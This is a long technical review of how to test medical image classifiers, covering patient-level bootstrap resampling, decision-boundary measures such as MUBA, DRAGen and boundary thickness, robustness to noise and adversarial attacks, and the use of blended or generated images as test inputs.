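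Medical studies that take several measurements from each patient often have the same problem. Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation of the area under the ROC*, simulated 100 subjects with six test results each. When nearly all the variation was between subjects, resampling individual results produced nominal 95% intervals that contained the true AUROC in as few as 55% of simulations. Resampling whole subjects raised this to 94%. When subjects hardly differed, both methods worked.

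The effect on real data can be large too. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* reports that resampling patients widened the intervals by median factors of 1.47 to 1.68, depending on the dataset. For one group of blood disorders, the study had 21 positive records from four patients, and the AUROC interval ran from 0.43 to 0.99. In *Machine-Learning-Assisted Risk Stratification for Tuberculosis Infection in High-Risk Groups Receiving Immunosuppressive Therapy*, the factor was about 2.6.

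A patient with several scans needs the same treatment, so the tester draws the patient and keeps all of that patient's scans together. This is only possible if the dataset records which patient each scan came from. *Enhanced Esophageal Cancer Detection Using Spectrum‐Aided Vision Enhancer* acknowledges that its images were not linked to patients, so its intervals could not account for repeated images of the same person. Byfield's team reports the number of scans but not the number of patients. If some patients contributed more than one scan, even the widest interval in the example is too narrow.

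Resampling can't add a kind of patient missing from the test set. If none of the 21 tumours is in the brainstem, for example, no bootstrap table will contain a brainstem tumour.

### What the fifty-triplet check covers

DRAGen blends images from three patients at a time, so patients recur in the same way. The smallest subgroup that Burgon and colleagues used, COVID-negative Black men in their 40s, had 87 patients, of whom about 17 would have been in the evaluation set. The fifty triplets drawn from those 17 have 150 places, so each patient would appear in about nine of them.

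To check whether fifty triplets per subgroup were enough, the team generated additional triplets for one ensemble and repeatedly drew random samples of different sizes from them. The composition of the decision regions hardly changed once samples had at least fifty triplets per subgroup. Drawing more triplets from the same X-rays would therefore have given nearly the same result, so the team could stop at fifty and save computing time.

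It doesn't establish what would happen with other patients. For T random triplets from n patients, the variance of the average composition is approximately

9ζ/n + (v − 9ζ/n)/T

where v is the variance of a single triplet's composition and ζ is the covariance of two triplets that share one patient. More triplets shrink only the second term. With made-up values of v = 0.09 and ζ = 0.01, the standard deviations are:

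| Patients | Triplets | New triplets from the same patients | New patients as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 50 | 0.041 | 0.084 |
| 17 | 500 | 0.013 | 0.074 |
| 34 | 50 | 0.042 | 0.066 |

The team's check corresponds to the third column, where using ten times as many triplets makes the result look very stable. The last column shows how much the result would vary between test sets. Doubling the number of patients reduces that variation more than using ten times as many triplets does. Burgon's main figures average eight subgroups per class, which would reduce 0.084 to about 0.030 if the subgroups varied independently and by equal amounts.

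The team's 25 data splits provide better evidence. The preferred classes stayed the same across five choices of evaluation patients, so they did not depend on one particular selection. But because the team retrained the classifiers for each split, the effect of changing the evaluation patients cannot be separated from the effect of changing the training data. The evaluation set was also always the same size, so the splits do not show how small it could have been.

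### The unknown sample size

Burgon and colleagues say they have no way to determine how large the test set must be, and the FDA's catalogue entry also lists the required number, per subgroup or overall, as unknown. Dividing patients into finer subgroups leaves fewer in each. The team considered separating two types of X-ray equipment, but some subgroups would then have had fewer than the three evaluation patients needed for a triplet.

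Manufacturers therefore cannot take a sample size from the tool's documentation. In draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks them to justify the sample size of their validation studies. It also asks them to try to include "reasonable numbers of patients for each subgroup", even when they make no claim about a particular subgroup.

A tester can at least measure the uncertainty for the patients at hand, though the bootstrap needs a change for triplets. Drawing 17 patients with replacement and then forming triplets from them would put the same patient into a triplet more than once about 17% of the time. The triangle then collapses to a line or a point, and its blends are no longer comparable with the others. Leaving out one patient at a time avoids this. The tester classifies the blends from all 680 possible triplets of the 17 patients, removes each patient's triplets in turn and recalculates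 the composition. If cᵢ is the composition without patient i and c̄ is the average of these values, then

standard error ≈ √[ (n − 1)/n × Σ(cᵢ − c̄)² ]

The FDA team could use its larger subgroups to find out how many patients are enough. One subgroup, COVID-negative white men in their 60s, had 385 patients, or about 77 in each evaluation set. The team could keep the classifier fixed, repeat the analysis on random selections of 10, 20 and 40 of these patients, and see how much the composition varies between selections of the same size. The answer might differ for another classifier or disease, but it would give hospitals a first estimate of how many patients to collect.

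## How boundary measures relate to error and robustness

Including more patients makes a boundary estimate more precise, but the estimate is useful only if it is related to the classifier's mistakes. A tester may want to use it to predict which scans the classifier is likely to get wrong, how accurate the classifier will be on new images, or how easily noise or a deliberate attack could change its answer. The evidence differs for each use, and much of it comes from small photographs.

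### Are mistakes close to the boundary?

MUBA relies on an earlier experiment with small greyscale images. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) measured how far images were from the nearest boundary point in any direction. Misclassified images were closer to the boundary on average than correctly classified ones.

For a linear classifier with score g(x) and a list of pixel weights w, this distance is

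distance = |g(x)| / ‖w‖

Networks have no such formula, so the team used an attack algorithm called DeepFool. It treats the network as linear around the image, moves to the point where this linear version's prediction would change, and repeats from there until the network's prediction changes. The result can overestimate the true distance but not underestimate it.

The team trained networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and measured how far 1,000 randomly picked images were from the decision boundary as training went on. Misclassified images were closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, whether or not the training included adversarial examples. The team published the distances only as graphs and left its detailed CIFAR-10 results for a later version.

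In almost any accurate classifier, the mistakes would be closer to the boundary than the correct answers. Mickisch and colleagues suggest that this gap arises because training penalizes wrong answers and so pushes the boundary towards them, but the gap can appear without that effect. Suppose the scores of diseased scans follow a bell curve with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of healthy scans follow the same curve with a mean of −2. With a threshold of 0 and ‖w‖ = 1, the classifier gets 2.3% of scans wrong. The mistakes are 0.37 units from the boundary on average and the correct answers 2.06 units, because few scans have scores far out on the wrong side.

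Finding that mistakes are close to the boundary also doesn't mean that most scans close to the boundary are mistakes. In the same example:

| Distance from the boundary | Share of all scans | Wrong answers among these scans | Share of all mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.4 | 4.7% | 31% | 64% |
| 0.4 or more | 95.3% | 0.9% | 36% |

A clinician who rechecked every scan within 0.4 units of the boundary would look at fewer than one scan in twenty and find nearly two thirds of the mistakes. That would be worthwhile, but the clinician would still miss the rest.

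### Disagreement and repeatability in medical images

In *Toward reliable computer-aided brain tumor diagnosis*, Pandurangan, Gowri and colleagues (2026) looked for difficult scans by comparing four classifiers. They trained a network on MRI scans labelled as glioma, meningioma, pituitary tumour or no tumour. They fed the network's 256 internal values for each scan to the network's own last layer, a nearest-neighbour classifier, a support vector machine and a random forest.

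The four classifiers disagreed on 108 of 1,405 test scans, and all four were wrong on another 25. Nearly all of these scans lay along the border between gliomas and meningiomas on a two-dimensional map of the internal values, and a few lay between healthy scans and pituitary tumours.

Disagreement among the four classifiers was only a partial warning of error. The nearest-neighbour classifier was the most accurate, with 48 mistakes. All four classifiers shared 25 of these, so the other 23 were among the 108 disputed scans. Its error rate was therefore 21% on disputed scans and 1.9% on the rest. However, a clinician who reviewed only the disputed scans would have missed more than half of the nearest-neighbour classifier's mistakes.

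The map probably exaggerates how much of the problem lies along one border. Only 18 of the nearest-neighbour classifier's 48 mistakes confused gliomas with meningiomas, and the share for the other three classifiers was between 44% and 57%. A map that compresses 256 values into two cannot preserve every distance, and it does not show how much a scan's pixels would have to change. All four classifiers also used the same internal values, so the mistakes they shared may come from the network rather than the scans. Separately trained networks would be a better test. The study also gives users of MUBA a reason to choose pairs of classes carefully, since blends of tumour and healthy scans are unlikely to show where a classifier separates two kinds of tumour.

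Another way to look for doubtful answers is to retrain a classifier many times and see which answers change. Whitney, Drukker and colleagues (2023), in *Role of sureness in evaluating AI/CADx*, did this with MRI measurements of 1,052 breast lesions, 201 benign and 851 malignant. They trained two kinds of classifier, linear discriminant analysis and a support vector machine, on 2,000 random samples of the lesions. For each lesion, they recorded the outputs of the classifiers trained without it. They defined "sureness" as 1 minus the width of the 95% confidence interval of these outputs. A lesion whose interval runs from 0.10 to 0.14 has a sureness of 0.96.

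The two kinds of classifier had almost the same AUROC, 0.822 and 0.819. Linear discriminant analysis gave the higher sureness for 146 benign lesions, meaning that its answers depended less on the training sample, but for 84 of these it was right less often than the support vector machine. The threshold helps explain how an answer can be stable but wrong. To detect 95% of cancers, linear discriminant analysis needed a median threshold of 0.06, and at that threshold a benign lesion with outputs between 0.10 and 0.14 is labelled malignant every time. Boundary distance describes a single trained classifier, and like sureness it cannot show that a stable answer is correct.

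### Mistakes far from the boundary

Some tumours look like a different disease. *From Classification to Clinical Trust* describes a brain tumour model that made 19 mistakes on its test set, including three meningiomas that it labelled as gliomas. Meningiomas normally grow outside the brain tissue and have a clear outline, but at least two of these looked like large masses inside the tissue. The study concludes that at least some of the model's mistakes came from unusual tumours rather than being arbitrary failures.

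In *A Hybrid Approach for Brain-Tumor Detection and Classification from MRI Images*, a neurosurgeon reviewed all 262 images that a model misclassified out of 15,595. He found the model's answer reasonable for 83 of them, given that it was based on only a single slice, and said that 5 would have confused him too. Another 27 had heavy noise or artifacts.

Neither study measured boundary distances. Still, a classifier that has learned what gliomas usually look like may well place a glioma-like meningioma deep inside the glioma region. Moving the boundary far enough to correct that error would probably make the classifier mislabel many real gliomas.

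Blending would not expose such a mistake either. If a tester blends the unusual meningioma with a typical one, the network's answer changes somewhere along the way, perhaps close to the middle. This is also what a correctly classified glioma would look like, with the long distance to the boundary seeming to be a safety margin, so the tester needs the true label to find the mistake. The network's confidence may not help, since Mickisch and colleagues found that their networks were usually confident about misclassified images too.

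Wrong labels in the training data can have the same effect. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022) trained networks of different sizes on photographs, some of them mislabeled. Large networks learned the wrong labels and confidently predicted them over large regions around the mislabeled photographs. A network could therefore misclassify a scan similar to a mislabeled training scan, and small changes to the scan would not change the answer.

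### Boundary geometry and accuracy on new images

Mickisch and colleagues found that the average boundary distance jumped after the first pass through the training data and then shrank while accuracy rose. A larger distance therefore does not imply a more accurate classifier, and choosing the version of the network with the largest distance would have selected one from very early in training.

It is unclear why the distances shrank. Overfitting is unlikely to be the cause, since they shrank while the error on test images was still falling. The networks also had the capacity for larger distances, because the same designs kept them when the team replaced half of each training batch with adversarial examples. Distances were about the same for training and test images, so comparing the two sets of distances would not have shown how well a network handled new images.

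Comparisons between fully trained networks have been more encouraging. According to Mickisch and colleagues, Jiang and others reported in 2019 that a measure based on the distances from training images to the decision boundary correlated with the generalization gap, the difference between accuracy on training images and on new ones.

In 2020, the machine learning conference NeurIPS held a competition to predict the generalization gap from a network and its training data. The winning entry combined the network's accuracy on blends of training images from the same class with a measure of how cleanly the network's internal values separated the classes. DRAGen also blends images within a class, but the competition entry used pairs of images and counted correct answers to rank networks.

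Gamba and colleagues studied a related property, the sharpness of the loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce). They altered training images step by step, for example by shifting them or changing their colours, and measured how abruptly the loss changed. As networks grew, sharpness rose and fell with the error on new images, much as the fragmentation of decision regions did in the experiments by Somepalli's team. But they also found cases in which a smoother network was no more accurate on new images, so smoothness alone does not reliably predict that accuracy.

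A hospital would have to apply these results carefully. Ranking many networks by a measurement is easier than using that measurement to judge whether one network is good enough. The new images in such experiments also usually come from the same collection as the training images, whereas a hospital's patients may differ from the developer's. Using DRAGen to predict a preferred class under population shift is closer to the hospital's problem, but the results have been mixed.

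### Boundary thickness

A crossing point locates the change of answer but does not show how gradual it is. One network may go from near-certainty in one class to near-certainty in the other within a few blends, while another takes half the line. Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, proposed boundary thickness as a measure of this. In the notation used earlier for blends, it is

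thickness = E[ ‖x₀ − x₁‖ × ∫₀¹ 1{low < d(x(α)) < high} dα ]

Here d is the network's probability for the predicted class of x₀ minus its probability for the predicted class of x₁. The expression in curly brackets is 1 where d is between the two limits and 0 elsewhere, so the integral is the share of the line where d is within the limits. Multiplying by the length of the line turns this share into a distance, and E is the average over many lines.

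Yang's team mainly used limits of 0 and 0.75. With two classes, the measured stretch starts at the boundary, where the probabilities are equal, and ends where the class of x₀ has a probability of 87.5%. If the mixing weight goes from 0.50 to 0.60 over that stretch, and the whole line is 40 units long, the thickness is 4 units. The team evaluated 128 points on each of 320 lines. Unlike MUBA, this measurement requires the network's probabilities, so a tester who sees only labels can't make it.

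For a linear classifier, one can calculate thickness directly. Suppose the probability of the first class is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the score. The difference d then reaches a value v when the score is ln((1 + v)/(1 − v)). In the shortest direction across the boundary, the score changes by ‖w‖ for every unit of distance. If the line is long enough to include both limits,

thickness = [ln((1 + high)/(1 − high)) − ln((1 + low)/(1 − low))] / ‖w‖

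With limits of 0 and 0.75, this is ln 7/‖w‖, or about 1.95/‖w‖.

Under this formula, doubling all the weights and the constant of a linear classifier halves its thickness, but the boundary does not move and every image keeps its label. Noise and attacks are exactly as likely to change the labels as before. Thickness therefore does not measure how much an image can change before its label changes, and any link between thickness and robustness has to be established by experiment.

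### Thickness and robustness on CIFAR-10

Yang and colleagues trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10 in three ways: with mixup, with ordinary training that includes weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and without weight decay. Mixup gave the thickest boundaries and training without weight decay the thinnest. Accuracy on photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and weather effects, was also highest with mixup and lowest without weight decay.

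The team then varied the adversarial training of a ResNet-18 network in five ways, for example by stopping early or penalizing large weights. Networks with thicker boundaries tended to resist attacks on test photographs better, and their resistance dropped less from training to test photographs. The average distance to the boundary, estimated in the direction of an attack, did not distinguish more robust networks from less robust ones.

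To thicken boundaries further, the team developed noisy mixup, which replaces some of the images in the training blends with random noise and adds a class called "none" for the noise. The results for ResNet-18 were:

| Test on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy with mixup | Accuracy with noisy mixup |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| Corrupted photographs | 78.5% | 83.6% |
| Attack prepared on another network | 46.3% | 78.0% |
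| Strongest direct attack | 2.0% | 11.7% |

Noisy mixup thickened the boundary, but accuracy may instead have improved because the network had trained on noise and some of the test corruptions were noise. Even with the thicker boundary, the strongest direct attack succeeded on 88% of photographs.

Mixup is also designed partly to produce a thick boundary. Yang's team proves that a two-class network that fits every blend perfectly has the greatest possible minimum thickness between the training images, where the minimum is taken over all pairs of limits a fixed distance apart. Finding a thick boundary along lines between training images may therefore show only that the training worked.

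### Why Yang's team measured towards adversarial examples

MUBA's lines run from one patient's image to another's. For most of their measurements, Yang and colleagues instead drew lines from training photographs to adversarial versions of the same photographs. Lines between different photographs would have taken less computation, because they require no attack, but they have two disadvantages.

A line between two photographs usually crosses the boundary at a slant, which makes the boundary look thicker than it is. For a linear classifier, the measured thickness is the true thickness divided by the cosine of the angle between the line and the shortest path across the boundary. At 60 degrees the measured thickness is twice the true value, and at 84 degrees it is almost ten times the true value. The team repeated its comparison of the three training methods using lines between random pairs of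 photographs. The methods ranked in the same order, but all the values were much larger.

A line that crosses the boundary several times can also have the same thickness as a line that crosses it once. Suppose d falls steadily from 1 to −1 along a line of 40 units. It is between 0 and 0.75 for 37.5% of the line, so the thickness is 15 units, and the nearest crossing is 20 units from the start. If d instead falls to −1, rises to 1 and falls to −1 again, three times as fast, the thickness is still 15 units, but the nearest crossing is less than 7 units from the start. An attack tends to find the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes, so a line towards an adversarial example is less likely to cross the boundary several times.

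Lines between images may therefore be good enough for comparing training methods, but they are a poor way to estimate how much a scan can change before its classification changes.

### Skin and breast images

Medical classifiers with similar accuracy can differ widely in robustness. In *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018) trained three networks on half of a set of 1,300 photographs of ten kinds of skin lesion and tested them on the other half. They also added random noise to the test images and, separately, attacked the networks with adversarial examples generated using other networks.

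| Network | Unaltered images | Random noise | Attacks, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 71.0% | 69.3% | 64.1% |
| Inception V4 | 81.0% | 76.1% | 63.3% |
| MobileNet | 80.0% | 64.7% | 56.4% |

Inception V4 and MobileNet were almost equally accurate on unaltered images, but MobileNet lost three times as many percentage points of accuracy when noise was added. The choice between the two Inception networks depends on how robustness is defined. Inception V3 lost the least accuracy under attack, but it was so much less accurate than Inception V4 on unaltered images that the two had almost the same accuracy after the attack.

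A year later, some of the same researchers measured boundary distances directly. In *Data Augmentation with Manifold Exploring Geometric Transformations for Increased Performance and Robustness*, Paschali, Simson and colleagues (2019) rotated, shifted and stretched images step by step, each time in the direction that brought the image closer to changing the classifier's answer. They divided the length of the path by the overall size of the image's pixel values, so that brighter images would not automatically have larger distances. Besides skin photographs, they used mammogram regions from 1,861 patients.

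The table lists these distances beside the accuracy of the same network designs on randomly rotated, shifted or stretched images. The accuracy figures are for networks trained only on unaltered images.

| Network | Skin: distance | Skin: accuracy | Breast: distance | Breast: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 2.13 | 65.2% | 1.51 | 72.3% |
| VGG16 | 2.66 | 69.9% | 1.24 | 24.4% |
| Inception V3 | 3.39 | 55.4% | 1.24 | 48.5% |

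Different designs had the largest distance in the two collections, so a good result on skin images does not guarantee one on mammograms. The design with the largest distance was also not always the most robust to random changes. ResNet18 ranked first on both measures for breast images, but Inception V3 had the largest distance and the lowest accuracy on skin images. The comparison is rough because the team measured distances on separately trained copies of the networks, and because searching for the most harmful rotation is a different test from applying a random one.

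Training with altered skin images from just before the boundary, where the classifier's answer changes, improved accuracy more than training with ordinary random rotations and flips. With these images added to the training data, ResNet18 classified 79.0% of randomly altered skin images correctly, compared with 69.6% after ordinary augmentation. On a different collection of skin photographs, the gains over ordinary augmentation were smaller: 0.1 percentage points for ResNet18, 3.2 for VGG16 and 4.9 for Inception V3. None of the three classified more than 39% of those photographs correctly.

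### Close boundaries in many directions

Adversarial attacks succeed because the boundary is close to most images in at least one direction. Paiton and colleagues found fifty such directions around each of their CIFAR-10 photographs and compared a normally trained ResNet-50 with one trained on adversarial examples.

The table gives accuracy after an alteration of a given length in the closest or the tenth-closest direction. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

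| Length of alteration | Ordinary, closest | Ordinary, tenth | Adversarial, closest | Adversarial, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |

An alteration of length 0.5 changes the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph by about 2 of 255 brightness levels on average. An alteration of this size changed every answer of the ordinary network in each of the ten closest directions. The boundary was also close between these directions, which contradicts the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points. This applies only to the boundary points that the team could count, which for the ordinary network covered as little as 40% of the sampled directions. In some directions, the boundary lay beyond the permitted pixel values.

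The training method affected boundary distances far more than the network's design did. An ordinary WideResNet-70 had almost the same distances as an ordinary ResNet-50, while adversarial training increased the distances for both designs. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 had much larger distances than the ordinary one but was about four percentage points less accurate on unaltered photographs, so accuracy was a poor guide to boundary distance. The comparison covers only two designs, with one training run for each version on CIFAR-10, though the team found little variation across five training runs on MNIST. A hospital may learn more by asking a manufacturer how it trained the network than by asking which design it used.

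The size of an alteration, measured as a distance in pixel values, does not determine how visible it is. In the team's examples for the adversarially trained network, an image of a ship altered by 1.12 units could pass for a car at first glance, while an image of a horse altered by 1.2 units still clearly showed a horse. The distance therefore can't be used to tell whether a clinician would notice the change.

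The team measured the boundary's curvature on 50 of the photographs, using networks with smooth activation functions. The boundary curved more near adversarial examples than between two test photographs, and near adversarial examples it curved more in the directions of attack than in random directions. Adversarial training made it flatter in both places. In a network without adversarial training, the fairly flat boundary between two patients' images is therefore a poor guide to its shape close to either image.

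### A distant crossing can hide a nearby boundary

Suppose that a healthy and a diseased scan are 40 units apart and a linear classifier changes its answer exactly halfway between them. MUBA records a crossing point of 0.5, which Byfield's team regards as ideal, and each scan appears to have a margin of 20 units. But if the line between the scans is 89 degrees from the perpendicular to the boundary, each scan is only 0.35 units from the boundary, because 20 × cos 89° = 0.35. A second classifier could have the same crossing point but a boundary perpendicular to the line, so that each scan is 20 units from it. MUBA would give identical results for both classifiers on this pair.

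Whether the nearby boundary matters depends on what might disturb the scan. An attacker who can calculate the shortest direction to the boundary can cross it with a change of slightly more than 0.35 units. On a 320 by 320 X-ray, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per pixel has a total length of about 3.2 units, nine times the distance to the boundary. But its component in the shortest direction has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so noise would almost never change the linear classifier's answer. Unlike random noise, a change of scanner may alter many scans in the same direction, and nobody knows in advance whether that direction leads towards the boundary.

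A tester should therefore choose the direction to suit the risk. Blends can test how the classifier separates patients, while repeated scans or realistic alterations can test the effects of noise and equipment. To test attacks, a tester with access to the network can run an algorithm such as DeepFool. A tester who sees only the predicted labels can prepare adversarial examples on another network, as Paschali and colleagues did in 2018, but a classifier that withstands those examples may still fail under a direct attack.

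### Unequal distances between groups of patients

Boundary distance can also differ between groups of patients for whom the classifier is equally accurate. Suppose the scores of diseased scans have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 for women, and a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 for men. With a threshold of 0, the classifier misses 2.3% of diseased patients in both groups. Then a new scanner lowers every score by 1:

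| Group | Average score before | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Men | 4 | 2.3% | 6.7% |

Error rates on the original test set did not reveal the problem. The women's scans were closer to the boundary on average, so the same change caused more errors on them. A tester who could read the scores would have noticed that they were closer before the new scanner arrived. A tester who sees only labels could look for this difference by altering every scan in the same small steps, for example in brightness or contrast, and counting how many labels in each group have changed after each step.

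Crossing points are less suitable for this comparison. If women's scans are closer together than men's, the same crossing point corresponds to a smaller margin for women. The tester must therefore convert crossing points into distances first. Even then, the nearest boundary may lie in another direction.

Unequal distances to the boundary might also explain the racial gaps in false positives that Lotfinia's team found in chest X-ray models, though the team did not measure those distances. DRAGen does not measure them either. It measures the composition of decision regions, and two groups with the same composition can be at very different distances from the boundary.

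## Whether blended scans are fair tests, and what generated images change

An even blend of two chest X-rays shows two hearts and two sets of ribs, each at half its normal contrast. No scanner produces such an image, so no hospital will send one to a classifier. A classifier could therefore give odd answers on blends and still be reliable on patients' scans, or the reverse. The MUBA and DRAGen papers respond to this objection in different ways.

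### Do blends fill the gap between the classes?

Byfield and colleagues concede that blends are "not necessarily the same as true test images". They argue that blends can still reveal the boundary, because the blends filled the gap between the healthy and diseased scans on their t-SNE plot of the network's last-layer values.

The plot is weak evidence that blends are close to real scans. t-SNE places similar images close together but mostly doesn't preserve longer distances. Each of the 60 blends between two scans differs only slightly from the next, so t-SNE is likely to draw them as an unbroken string whatever the middle ones look like. If a tester faded each healthy scan to black and then faded in the tumour scan, the middle images would be blank, but the plot would probably still show strings connecting the two classes.

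Burgon and colleagues considered using plots of this kind for DRAGen but decided against it. They point out that reducing many dimensions to a few always distorts distances and angles, and that the result depends heavily on the settings and the images included.

A better test would measure distances using the full list of last-layer values. If a new scan is typically 5 units from its nearest neighbour among the other scans, the argument by Byfield's team holds up for a blend 6 units from its nearest scan, but a blend 20 units away is unlike the scans the network normally processes. Even a small distance would only show how this network represents the blend. A network discards much of an image before its last layer, so a blend could match real scans there and still look unlike any scan a radiologist has seen.

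### Do blends stay close to real scans?

Burgon's team argues that using real source images keeps the blends near the data manifold, and that blending three images keeps them closer to it than blending two. Simple geometry doesn't support the claim about the third image. If three scans are all a distance D apart, an even blend of two is 0.5D from each, and an even blend of all three is 0.58D from each. Averaged over all mixing weights, the nearest source scan is 0.25D away for pairs and 0.35D away for triplets. However, these are distances to the source scans, and the manifold itself might pass close to the middle of the triangle they form. Choosing patients from the same subgroup, as DRAGen does, may help more than adding a third image, because similar patients' scans are probably closer together.

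A blend of two real images is not necessarily close to any other realistic image. For example, if every realistic image had exactly one small spot of fixed brightness on a dark background, an even blend of two such images would have two spots at half brightness. The realistic images nearest to it would be the two sources, and no other blend of the two would be as far from its nearest source.

A small tumour behaves like the spot. Overall brightness is less of a problem, since the average of two normal levels is also normal. The objection is therefore most serious for classifiers that look for small, local findings. Testers can reduce the double anatomy by aligning the scans first or by blending only scans that look alike, but the second option leaves fewer pairs.

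### What is the right answer for a midpoint?

Even if an evenly blended image looked real, a tester would need to know how the classifier should label it. Researchers have handled such images in at least three ways.

Mixup gives a blended image a mixed label as a training target, and developers can judge that label by whether the trained network improves. A test label has to meet a stricter standard because it determines whether an answer counts as a mistake.

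A second option is to train the classifier to reject blends. In *Controlling Over-Generalization and Its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection*, Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2018) observed that networks divide the whole space of images among the known classes, including areas that contain no relevant images. They added a class called "dustbin" and trained it partly on equal blends of two images. Each blend combined a correctly classified image with its nearest neighbour from another class, with distance measured using the network's internal values. They also trained it on photographs from unrelated collections, because blends cover only the area between the classes.

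Abbasi's team tested the method on handwritten digits and small photographs. The networks with a dustbin class classified slightly fewer test images correctly, but they also misclassified fewer, because they rejected some that they would otherwise have got wrong. On a line between a diseased and a healthy scan, such a network might classify blends as diseased up to a healthy share of 0.35, reject them up to 0.65 and classify them as healthy after that. MUBA would record two crossing points, and its error curve would count every rejected blend as a mistake, even though the developer intended the network to reject them.

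The third position is that the midpoint has no right answer. In *DreamOn*, Lerch, Huber and colleagues (2024) trained breast ultrasound classifiers on generated images that combine features of two classes. They note that some benign lesions mimic malignant ones and some look intermediate, but that there is "no continuum" between the categories. Diagnostic guidelines assign each finding to one category or another. They still used mixed labels for training, which they say made the classifiers more robust.

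This third position is the most convincing for testing, because an intermediate appearance is different from an intermediate disease. Under the microscope, for example, some lung tumours could be either adenocarcinoma or squamous cell carcinoma. Pathologists can then stain the tissue for proteins that help to tell the two cancers apart. A patient's ambiguous image can therefore still have a right answer, but a blend can't be checked this way because no tissue corresponds to it.

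Blended scans have no correct label, which undermines MUBA's error curve but not its crossing points, since locating where the classifier's prediction changes doesn't require a correct label.

### Interpolation inside a generative model

A generative model's generator G turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image that resembles the model's training images. Some models also have an encoder E, which finds a code for an existing image. To interpolate between two scans, a tester encodes both, moves in small steps from one code to the other, and decodes each step into an image:

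z(t) = t × E(x₀) + (1 − t) × E(x₁)

x(t) = G(z(t))

If the model has no encoder, the tester can choose the two codes directly. The classifier then labels each decoded image, just as it would label a blend.

A good generator might encode each one-spot image by the spot's position. Halfway between images with spots at positions 10 and 30, it would draw one spot of full brightness at position 20. This image looks realistic, unlike the blend. But if the spot represents a tumour and position 20 lies outside the organ where that kind of tumour grows, the image is anatomically impossible.

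Encoding and decoding a scan rarely reproduces it exactly. If the model omits a small tumour, the classifier may label the reconstruction "healthy" even though it found the tumour in the original. The tester should therefore classify the reconstructions of both scans and set aside any pair in which either label has changed.

Unlike a mixing weight, the position t also does not measure distance. A generated image may hardly change between t = 0 and t = 0.4, then change greatly by t = 0.5. A second generator trained on the same scans could space the changes differently, so a crossing at t = 0.5 has no special meaning. Two testers can compare positions only if they use the same generator.

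Generated images can add information that blends cannot, even for a linear classifier. Images on a generated path are not averages of the two scans, so they can score higher or lower than both. The new information comes from the images used to train the generator, so the test result also depends on the patients in that training set.

A tester can also start from a single image and move its code in whatever direction changes the classifier's answer. The result is a counterfactual image, which shows what would have to be different for the classifier to answer differently. Joung, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Probing Network Decisions*, describe the procedure:

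z = G⁻¹(x)

new z = z + λ × (gradient of the target score with respect to z)

λ is the step size, and the tester repeats the second line before decoding the final code. Joung's team used a normalizing flow, a generator that can also run in reverse to calculate an image's code directly. They changed images of handwritten digits, and their target was a second network's estimate of whether the classifier was right. In a medical test, the target could be the score for the opposite diagnosis.

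This procedure resembles an adversarial attack, except that it adjusts the generator's codes instead of individual pixels. With a good generator, the resulting change should be visible and meaningful. The tester can work from one patient's scan, but normally needs access to the classifier's weights to calculate the gradient.

### Intermediate lung cancers

Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022) provide an early medical example in *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*. They trained classifiers to distinguish lung adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma on microscope slides, then trained StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN), on the same 941 slides. A GAN trains an image generator against a second network, which learns to distinguish generated images from real ones.

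The team generated 1,000 images of each of the two cancers, then made 1,000 intermediate images by interpolating between the codes for the two classes. The classifier generally gave the expected answer for the images of a single cancer. Its outputs for the intermediate images were spread evenly between the two cancers, which the team took as confirmation that these images were intermediate in appearance.

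The even spread of outputs also shows that many of these images were not at the classifier's boundary, where outputs would be near the threshold. The classifier placed many of the images firmly in one class or the other. A midpoint between the generator's codes is therefore a reasonable place to start looking for the boundary, but the tester still has to find where the classifier's answer changes.

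Dolezal's team next combined intermediate images into artificial slides, gave each a random diagnosis, and added them to the training and validation data. With the largest share of artificial slides, AUROC fell from 0.939 to 0.811. Some of this fall was unavoidable because no classifier can predict a random diagnosis. If half of the slides have random labels and the AUROC among the real slides stays at 0.939, the overall AUROC cannot exceed about 0.86.

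The team tested whether a measure of uncertainty could filter out the artificial slides. They ran the network 30 times on each image, with different parts switched off at random each time, and measured how much the outputs varied. At most 0.8% of the intermediate slides received a high-confidence answer, compared with 71% to 93% of the real slides.

This could mean that the networks recognized ambiguous tissue. They could also have recognized traces left by the generator, since the artificial slides in the training data all had random labels. Adding generated slides of one cancer, with correct labels, would have helped to tell these explanations apart. The team trained the GAN only once because training required so much computing, so it is also unclear how much the results depend on that particular generator.

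*DreamOn* did include such a control. Lerch's team made one set of ultrasound images from mixtures of two classes and another from single classes. Both sets contained checkerboard patterns, a common fault in generated images. The team trained classifiers on real images plus one of the two sets, then tested them on scans with three kinds of added noise. In all nine combinations of noise type and high noise level, the classifiers trained on mixtures had the higher median accuracy. The gap ranged from less than 1 to 18 percentage points. The checkerboard patterns alone therefore cannot explain the benefit. However, the scans came from the public breast ultrasound collection in which Pawłowska's team found many duplicates, and the test set had only 90 images.

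### Generators that aim for the boundary

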